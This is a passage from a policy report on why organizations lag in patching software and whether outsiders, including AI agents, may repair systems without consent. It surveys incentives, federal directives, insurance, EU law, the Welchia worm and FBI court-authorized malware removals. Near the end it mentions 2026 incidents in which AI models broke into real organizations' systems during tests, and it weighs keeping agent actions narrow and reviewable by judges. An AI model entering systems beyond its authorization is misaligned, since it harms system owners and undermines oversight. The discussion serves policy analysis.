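If the retailer were fined $500,000, the amount of harm to others, patching would be worth $40,000 to it. Varian shows that such a fine produces the right level of effort in the total-effort case if it falls on the party that can reduce the risk at the lowest cost. A small retailer might go bankrupt before paying the fine, which would weaken the incentive.

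A rebate of a little over $5,000 would also change the retailer's choice. *Network Software Security and User Incentives* (August and Tunca, 2006) compared rebates with mandatory patching, a tax on using the software, and leaving users to decide. For commercial software, rebates did better than the other options when both the security risk and the cost of patching were high. If AI made patching cheap, those two conditions would occur together less often.

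August and colleagues propose that vendors charge users for the right to refuse updates. Users who give up the right would get automatic patches and could pay less. The retailer might accept, while the chemical plant would pay to keep control of its restarts. In the model, this pricing can make software safer and more profitable. But when automatic patching is very cheap, it can leave society worse off, partly because it drives some users away.

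### Deadlines for US federal agencies

Government orders have the best evidence of getting organizations to patch. CISA's Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 22-01, issued in 2021 and replaced by BOD 26-04 in 2026, gave federal civilian agencies a deadline for fixing each flaw on the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list. Agencies had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek notes that the order didn't penalize those that missed a deadline.

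Agencies had complied poorly with earlier orders. It took two years for all of them to meet a 45-day deadline, according to The Stack's *US Agencies given two weeks to patch 100+ exploited vulns*. In fiscal 2018, they dealt on time with 52% of the significant flaws found by government scans, against a target of 80%, according to CISA's parent department, DHS (2019).

Bitsight compared agencies with organizations that could see the same list but had no duty to follow it. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% on time and the others fixed 34.2%. Across all deadlines, agencies fixed 63% more flaws on time than the others.

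The order may not explain the whole gap, because agencies may also differ from other organizations in budget and staff. But being part of government is unlikely to explain the gap, since Bitsight's government category, which also includes state and local bodies, was among the slower sectors. Even with a binding order, agencies missed nearly half of the one-week deadlines.

CISA's own figures are consistent with this. Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley report in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* that the share of listed flaws exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies and by 31% among state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's scanning service but were not bound by the order.

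Sistany explains that a deadline can work for agencies because CISA receives data on their flaws through a monitoring system that it required first. If a regulator instead relies on what organizations choose to report, the easiest way to comply is to look for fewer flaws. An AI agent's inventory could supply similar data for private companies, but a company that expects a regulator to read the inventory has a reason to refuse the agent.

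Evidence from other regulated sectors is weaker. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) found faster repair in sectors such as healthcare and telecommunications but only presumed that regulation was the reason.

### Insurance and contracts

Insurance can weaken the incentive to patch. If a policy covers all but $30,000 of the retailer's loss, patching saves the retailer an average of only $1,500. An insurer can counter this by scanning the retailer's public machines and charging more, or paying out less, if the retailer has not patched old flaws.

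An insurer with many customers also has a reason to care about harm to others. If it covers the retailer's whole loss and more than a fifth of the $500,000 that others would lose, its expected payout is more than $20,000, so it would gain by paying for the patch itself.

Kunreuther and Heal propose combining insurance with regulation and third-party inspections, according to Wharton Magazine. Their argument is based on a model and doesn't show how much faster insured organizations patch. Scans from outside a network miss internal machines, so an insurer that relied on them would reward a retailer whether it fixed a server or hid it from the scans.

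Contracts can reach suppliers that no regulator supervises. CISA's *BOD 22-01* applied to systems that outside companies ran for federal agencies. In the Luta Security critique of Gold Eagle, Moussouris calls on organizations to enforce contractual liability when they buy software. Sistany thinks purchasing is the fastest way to influence vendors because it needs no new law.

Sistany suggests that buyers ask what share of known flaws a vendor fixed before release. They should also ask how the vendor searched for flaws, since it could raise that share by searching less. A hospital could go further and require a scanner's manufacturer to deliver urgent fixes within a set time.

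Requiring patching in a mass-market license is less promising. According to Government Technology, August and Tunca found that mandating patching in the user contract doesn't work. A hospital can check on one important supplier and withhold payment, but a software company can't easily do the same with millions of users.

### Product liability and the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's new liability rules apply mainly to manufacturers. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person has to show that a defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Defects include missing software updates that were under the manufacturer's control and a failure to address vulnerabilities, according to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*.

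EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring their laws into line with the directive, according to Covington (2025). It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, so it doesn't cover a scanner that a hospital bought in 2020. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made that date one day earlier. European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the directive covers harm to people, so an injured patient could claim, but the hospital couldn't recover its own business losses.

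The Cyber Resilience Act sets rules for products with digital parts. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Jones Day (2026) notes that these reporting duties cover products already on the market. Most other duties, including those on fixing flaws, start on 11 December 2027.

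Neither law makes the hospital install anything. The Act requires products to be secure, provided that any necessary updates have been installed. Another EU law, NIS2, requires essential organizations to have a process for handling vulnerabilities, but Sistany points out that it doesn't require them to fix a particular flaw by a particular date.

Manufacturers can also be slow to fix flaws. They have to report a flaw only once someone exploits it, so a manufacturer can find a flaw, rate it and postpone the fix without telling its customers. One compliance specialist told Sistany that manufacturers would fix such flaws early to avoid the 24-hour rule. Sistany accepts that the rule affects which flaws they fix first, but doubts that it gives them the engineers to fix more.

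Liability for owners would need a different design. Varian shows that where security depends on the weakest link, making one party pay for all harm regardless of fault doesn't generally work, because everyone's effort is necessary and parties that expect full compensation have little reason to protect themselves. A negligence rule, under which only those who fall below a set standard of care have to pay, can give everyone a reason to meet the standard. If AI made patching cheaper, that would be a reason to raise the standard.

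### Free help and disconnection

Free help suits organizations that don't know about their flaws or can't fix them. CISA scans the internet-facing machines of any US infrastructure operator that signs up, then tells the operator what it found. Enrollment rose by 201% in two years, according to ExecutiveGov. Over a similar period, repair times for flaws on the KEV list fell by 50% for critical ones and 25% for high-severity ones, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Participants took around 200 days to fix problems with encrypted connections in 2022 and under 50 in 2024, according to MeriTalk.

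These results have no control group. Participants volunteered, and enrollment roughly tripled, so the later averages cover a different set of organizations. The notification experiments after Heartbleed are stronger evidence that a warning speeds up some repairs, though most owners need more than one. Bitsight found that smaller organizations took longer to fix listed flaws. An agent that did the testing would help them more than another scan.

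If the retailer's partners disconnect it from their networks until it patches, an intruder can do them less harm. If the harm to others fell to zero, the retailer's decision not to spend $20,000 would no longer be a problem for anyone else. The threat of disconnection can also lead the retailer to patch, because patching becomes the cheaper option if losing access would cost it more than $5,000.

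Partners shouldn't use this threat against a hospital if carrying it out would stop urgent referrals. They could instead block only the vulnerable service and keep a tested alternative open, such as a separate referral line. The next section covers repairing the hospital's machines without its consent.

### What AI changes for laggards

AI makes only some parts of patching easier. An agent can test an update on a copy of a council's system, but it can't bring forward the shutdown a chemical plant needs to install one. If the number of urgent flaws rises by 78% again, an organization will have to make 78% more repairs to fix the same share of them.

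An AI agent with a current software inventory could also ensure that almost no organization fails to patch because it doesn't know it is exposed. But once the agent has recorded a flaw, the owner can no longer claim ignorance of it. Sistany notes that a documented decision to postpone a fix is unusually good evidence in a liability case against a manufacturer. Owners might fear that their own records would be used against them in the same way and tell their agents not to look for flaws, unless the law protects owners who search and then act within a reasonable time.

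Attacks on organizations that do not patch are getting faster. August and colleagues recount that Microsoft released a patch in March 2017 for a flaw that the WannaCry ransomware used two months later to hit more than 200,000 computers. A month after that, NotPetya used the same flaw and cost the shipping company Maersk $200 million to $300 million. An attacker whose AI model can turn a patch into an exploit needs much less time, so waiting two months to patch is riskier today.

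Faster attacks would give organizations that choose not to patch more reason to do so, but would mostly hurt those that can't. If the retailer's risk rose from 5% to 8%, patching would be worth $24,000 to it, and it would patch even at the old cost. But the council's technician would still be busy, and the average harm that an exposed organization imposes on others would rise from $25,000 to $40,000.

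Attackers' use of AI also makes it riskier for an organization to rely on others to patch. When attacks took scarce expertise, the last few exposed organizations might not have been worth finding. An AI agent can search for all of them at low cost, so an organization's chance of being attacked may no longer fall much as others patch.

### Whether to publish who is exposed

A public ranking of the organizations slowest to patch would put pressure on the unwilling ones and help customers choose safer suppliers, but it would also give attackers a list of targets. Sistany raises a related concern that because BOD 26-04's criteria are public, attackers can work out which kinds of flaws agencies are likely to leave until last.

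Bitsight's *Slicing through CISA's KEV Catalog* offers a partial reply. Bitsight looks at organizations from outside, as attackers do, so if it can detect a listed flaw, attackers probably can too. AI makes such scans cheaper, which strengthens this reply. But a ranking would save attackers the work of matching machines to their owners and show them which owners are slow to respond. The reply also doesn't apply to internal machines.

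A ranking could also mislead customers. The chemical plant would look as negligent as the retailer, and an organization could raise its rank by blocking the scanner.

A safer approach is to tell the owner first, then others with a reason to know, such as its insurer or regulator. The public can get figures for whole industries, as in Bitsight's report, and the names of organizations only after they have fixed the flaws. Agents could also prove to verified partners that their organizations have patched. If most did so, a partner would notice which organizations had not offered proof and could ask why, without anyone publishing a list of them.

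## Fixing systems without the owner's consent

Suppose a hospital's website runs on a server with a serious flaw. Attackers are exploiting the flaw elsewhere, and the hospital has not answered three warnings from a coordinator. Without the hospital's consent, the coordinator's AI agent could enter the server through the same flaw, install the patch and leave.

The argument for doing so has four premises:

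1. The flaw endangers other people as well as the owner.
2. Nobody can reach the owner in time.
3. The repair is safe.
4. Whoever makes the repair has standing, meaning a recognized right to act and a duty to answer for the result.

### Objections to each premise

The danger to others varies a great deal. A server that attackers already control may be attacking other organizations now, while one that is only unpatched may never harm anyone. Often, the hospital's partners can also protect themselves by blocking the server, without anyone having to enter it.

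An owner who hasn't answered may still be dealing with the problem. After Heartbleed, most of the contacts who never replied to a notice had started patching anyway. Other owners have good reasons to wait, like the chemical plant in the previous section. A hosting company or internet provider may also be able to reach an owner who ignores email from strangers.

An outsider can't easily judge whether a repair is safe, because it doesn't know what the server does or whether an engineer is on duty. Suppose patching prevents an average loss of $40,000, counting harm to the hospital and to others, but has a 2% chance of causing a $3 million outage. That risk costs $60,000 on average, so the forced repair does more harm than good. If the server fails, the hospital's staff also won't know what changed or whom to call.

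Good intentions don't give anyone the right to enter the hospital's server. If every well-meaning stranger could enter it, two agents might make conflicting changes on the same night. The hospital's staff would have to treat each entry as a break-in, and a real intruder could claim to have been making repairs.

### The Welchia worm

In August 2003, a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows. Somebody released a second worm, Welchia, which entered computers through the same flaw. Welchia deleted Blaster's program file, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer (Naraine, 2003, *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*).

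Welchia then looked for more computers by sending each address a short message to see whether anything answered. Thousands of infected machines doing this at once swamped company networks. The worm could also get in through a flaw in Microsoft's web server, so companies that had patched only the Blaster flaw were still at risk. Vincent Weafer of the security company Symantec told Naraine that Welchia was keeping administrators from cleaning up after Blaster. They had to go from desk to desk to remove it by hand.

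The Welchia worm hit the US Navy's new intranet, among other networks. The intranet had about 97,000 users, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). Nicholas Weaver, a computer scientist at Berkeley, cited a news report that three quarters of the network had been unusable. In a mailing-list message, he called this the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

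Welchia installed Microsoft's own patch, and most of the reported disruption came from the way the worm spread. An agent working through a fixed list of machines would avoid the flood of traffic, but it would still restart computers while people were using them, and owners would still have nobody to complain to.

### Repairs that US courts have approved

The FBI has entered private computers to remove intruders' software several times, each time with a court's permission. In early 2021, hackers broke into organizations' mail servers through previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange and left web shells, small programs that let an intruder control a server through a web page. Microsoft publicized the flaws on 2 March. Owners removed thousands of web shells, but hundreds remained at the end of the month.

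In April the FBI got a warrant to remove the remaining shells of one early hacking group. According to its application, published with the US Department of Justice's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), agents would enter each shell with its password, copy it as evidence, and send a command that made the server delete only the shell. The FBI had tested the command on its own server and briefed an outside expert on the code. The warrant lasted 14 days and barred agents from copying anything but the shells or changing how the servers worked.

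The operation succeeded, but it didn't patch the flaws or look for other malware, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* (2021). Attackers could therefore install a new web shell on an unpatched server the same day the operation removed the old one.

The PlugX case involved many more computers. Hackers paid by the Chinese government used this malware to steal files. It spreads through USB drives and contacts a control server for instructions. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aime and Meslay, 2024) reports that researchers at the French security company Sekoia studied that traffic for six months and counted 2.5 million internet addresses in more than 170 countries. They found that they could send infected computers a command to remove the malware. Security Affairs' *French authorities launch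 disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts* explains that Sekoia let others decide whether to do so because of possible legal problems.

French police later gained access to the control server, and the FBI worked with them to clean US machines. When an infected computer made contact, the server requested its internet address. If the address was in the United States, the server sent the malware a command to delete its files, its startup settings and finally itself. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* states that tests found no effect on legitimate files or functions.

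The operation deleted PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks, according to the US Department of Justice's January 2025 announcement, *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. At least 45,000 US IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but one computer can use many addresses over time, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show how many infections the FBI missed. An infected USB drive could also bring the malware back, so the 4,258 figure doesn't show how many computers stayed clean.

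Two operations in 2026 continued this approach. In April the FBI announced Operation Masquerade, which dealt with home and small-office routers that Russian military intelligence had hijacked. The intruders had changed the settings the routers used to look up websites' addresses so that they could send some users to fake login pages. *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network* describes commands that switched the routers back to their internet providers' lookup services and blocked the intruders' original way in. MeriTalk reported that officials didn't say how many routers they had targeted.

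In November the US Department of Justice announced that it had removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers, some of them running WordPress sites. Criminals had used Gootloader in ransomware attacks on at least 44 US victims, who lost about $28.8 million, according to the department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026). The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit, worked with internet providers to notify victims and help them clean up.

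| Operation | US machines | What the FBI changed | What it left to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange, 2021 | hundreds | deleted one group's web shells | patching, and finding other malware |
| PlugX, 2024–2025 | about 4,258 computers and networks | made the malware delete itself | preventing reinfection |
| Masquerade, 2026 | routers in more than 23 states | reset lookup settings and blocked the original way in | updating or replacing the router |

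### Why patching is a bigger step than removing malware

The FBI could safely assume that owners would agree to the removal of a web shell, because hardly any owner wants one and removing it wouldn't break anything they rely on. It can't assume the same about a patch, because a sensible owner may want to test it first or wait for a planned shutdown.

Malware removal is also easier to test than a patch. Copies of the same malware behave in much the same way everywhere, so a test on one machine is good evidence of how removal will go on the others. A patch, however, changes a program that each owner has set up differently and connected to other programs.

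Removing malware can still do harm. The owner may need the file to work out what the intruder did, so the FBI had good reason to keep copies. An owner who hears that the FBI removed the shell may also assume the server is now safe.

Masquerade falls between removal and patching. It was a mitigation, because iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* describes changed settings, despite the word "patched" in its headline. Owners could undo the changes with the reset button, which would presumably also reopen the intruders' way in unless the owner had updated the router's software.

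Even so, the FBI now intervenes more directly than it once did. Brett Leatherman, the bureau's cyber chief, described four operations against Russian hackers since 2018 in CyberScoop's *Inside the FBI’s router takedown that cut off APT28’s ‘tremendous access’*. In the first, the FBI only seized a web domain that infected routers contacted. By 2026, it was changing the routers to keep intruders from returning.

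### What the law allows

US law makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorization. It defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, a program or a system. A volunteer who patches a hospital's server without permission and restarts it has deliberately made it unavailable, if only for a few minutes. The definition makes no exception for good motives, though prosecutors might decline to bring a case.

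The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is similar. It bans knowingly accessing programs or data without authorization. It separately bans unauthorized acts by people who intend to impair a computer or are reckless about whether they impair one, even if the impairment is temporary. Neither offense requires a wish to do harm.

In the US, a warrant can authorize investigators to act on a computer without its owner's consent. For the Exchange and PlugX operations, the FBI used Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the federal criminal procedure rules, which lets one judge approve remote searches across the country when an investigation concerns damaged computers in five or more judicial districts. The judge hears only from the government. In both operations, the FBI asked to delay telling owners because publicity might have led the hackers to change their malware. The FBI therefore didn't have to ask every owner and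 get no answer before acting.

The rule covers only computers that somebody has already "damaged without authorization". A web shell meets that condition, but an unpatched flaw that nobody has used doesn't seem to. On this reading, the FBI couldn't use the rule to enter the hospital's server unless attackers had already broken into it. Even then, the rule lets agents search the server and seize or copy data, and installing a patch is hard to describe as any of these. Masquerade also blocked the intruders' original way in, which suggests that courts accept some protective changes, but only on routers that intruders had already compromised.

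Japan has taken a different approach by letting the government act to prevent attacks as well as investigate them. Two laws passed in May 2025 let the authorities enter and disable computers used in serious cyberattacks before they cause major harm (Recorded Future, *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy*, 2026). Since the program started on 1 October 2026, police and the armed forces have been allowed to break into a server and delete harmful programs when they detect signs of an attack, and an independent committee assesses whether their actions were appropriate (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan launches active cyberdefense program*, 2026). Later that month, the government announced that it would disable computers being used for attacks (Ziegler, *Japans Regierung kündigt harte Maßnahmen gegen Cyberangriffe an*, 2026).

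Japan's government has reason to look abroad, since 99.4% of the attack traffic its agencies observed in 2024 came from foreign addresses. Some of the computers at those addresses may belong to people who don't know that attackers are using them. But *Japan's New Active Cyber Defense Law*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, describes the targets as attackers' infrastructure, such as malicious servers. The hospital's unpatched server would be a target only if somebody was using it to attack others.

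### Consent given in advance

The hospital could avoid most of these problems by agreeing to repairs before an emergency. Many owners already do this when they switch on automatic updates or pay a company to maintain their systems. Nobody can know in advance which flaws will be found, so the agreement has to cover flaws in general, though it can be specific about everything else.

Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act, consent has to cover access "of the kind in question". This is also a sensible test outside the law. A hospital that switches on automatic updates has agreed to updates from the software's maker, but not to a clearinghouse's agent installing an AI-written patch that the maker has never seen.

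The CrowdStrike outage shows what can go wrong when it is unclear which kinds of change a customer has consented to. Customers who had chosen to delay new versions of the program still got the faulty settings file, although they could reasonably have expected their choice to apply to settings files too.

A useful agreement for the hospital's web server might be:

```
who:        the hosting company's repair agent
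machines:   the public web server and its standby
may do:     install the maker's signed updates; block a service
may not:    read patient records; change any other machine
when:       01:00 to 05:00, after a message to the duty engineer
emergency:  if attacks are under way and nobody answers within
            30 minutes, block the service but do not restart
ends:       after one year, or when the hospital withdraws
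```

The emergency line applies when nobody can reach the owner. It lets the agent take a step that is easy to undo but leaves the restart to the hospital.

A short form on which somebody chose these limits is stronger evidence of consent than a long license that nobody reads. A coordinator could offer the form to every organization it notifies, with the least intrusive options already selected. Owners who ignore the form would not have consented, even to those options. The person who signs must also have the authority to do so.

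### Which safeguards an AI agent could meet

The courts' safeguards in the FBI cases were a narrow scope, prior testing, notice to owners and review by a judge. An AI agent could do much of the work for the first three.

| Safeguard | What an agent could do | What needs a public authority |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | list the infected machines and the exact change for each | deciding how wide the list may be |
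| Prior testing | try the change on many kinds of system | deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Notice | find contact details and write to each owner | getting internet providers to contact customers they can't name to outsiders |
| Review | keep a complete record of what it did | refusing permission, and hearing complaints |

AI could help most with testing. The FBI tested its Exchange command on its own server. For an operation against Snake, a different piece of malware, it first worked on infected computers whose owners had agreed, then asked a court for permission to act on the rest, according to an FBI affidavit. An AI agent could first try a command on hundreds of copies of the software, each configured differently, and then on the machines of owners who volunteer.

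Keeping the scope narrow is harder with an agent that decides what to do as it goes. The judge in the Exchange case could see the form of the delete command before the FBI sent it. If an agent writes a new command for each server, nobody can show a judge beforehand what it will do. After the 2026 incidents in which models broke into real organizations' systems during tests, a judge would have good reason to refuse a request to use such an agent. An AI could instead help write and test a fixed command, which conventional software would send only to the approved machines.

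To notify owners, a coordinator has to find the right address and be believed. If a stranger's AI agent emails a hospital to say it has changed the hospital's server, the message looks like a scam or an admission of a crime. The FBI wrote from an official address, asked providers to pass messages on, and published notices on its website. A private coordinator would need a public body to confirm that its message was genuine.

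No AI agent can provide the review, even if a second AI checks the first one's work. An owner needs someone independent who can refuse the operation and whom the owner can hold to account. The PlugX warrants also show the value of permission that expires. Each warrant lasted 14 days, so the FBI needed nine in about four months, and its application for the ninth described the progress so far.

This process is slow compared with an attack. The FBI's permission to enter the Exchange servers took effect 38 days after Microsoft disclosed the flaws. An AI could shorten the preparation by compiling the list and running the tests in a day, but a judge would still need time to understand the request. For the hospital, an agreement made in advance would allow a response that same night.

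A worldwide operation would also need permission from many governments. Sekoia offered affected countries a "sovereign disinfection process", in which each country decides whether to disinfect the machines on its own territory. An AI coordinator could track which governments had agreed, for which machines and until what date, and block the disinfection command from reaching any other machines. If 20 of 170 countries agreed, it would have to leave the infected machines in the other 150 alone.
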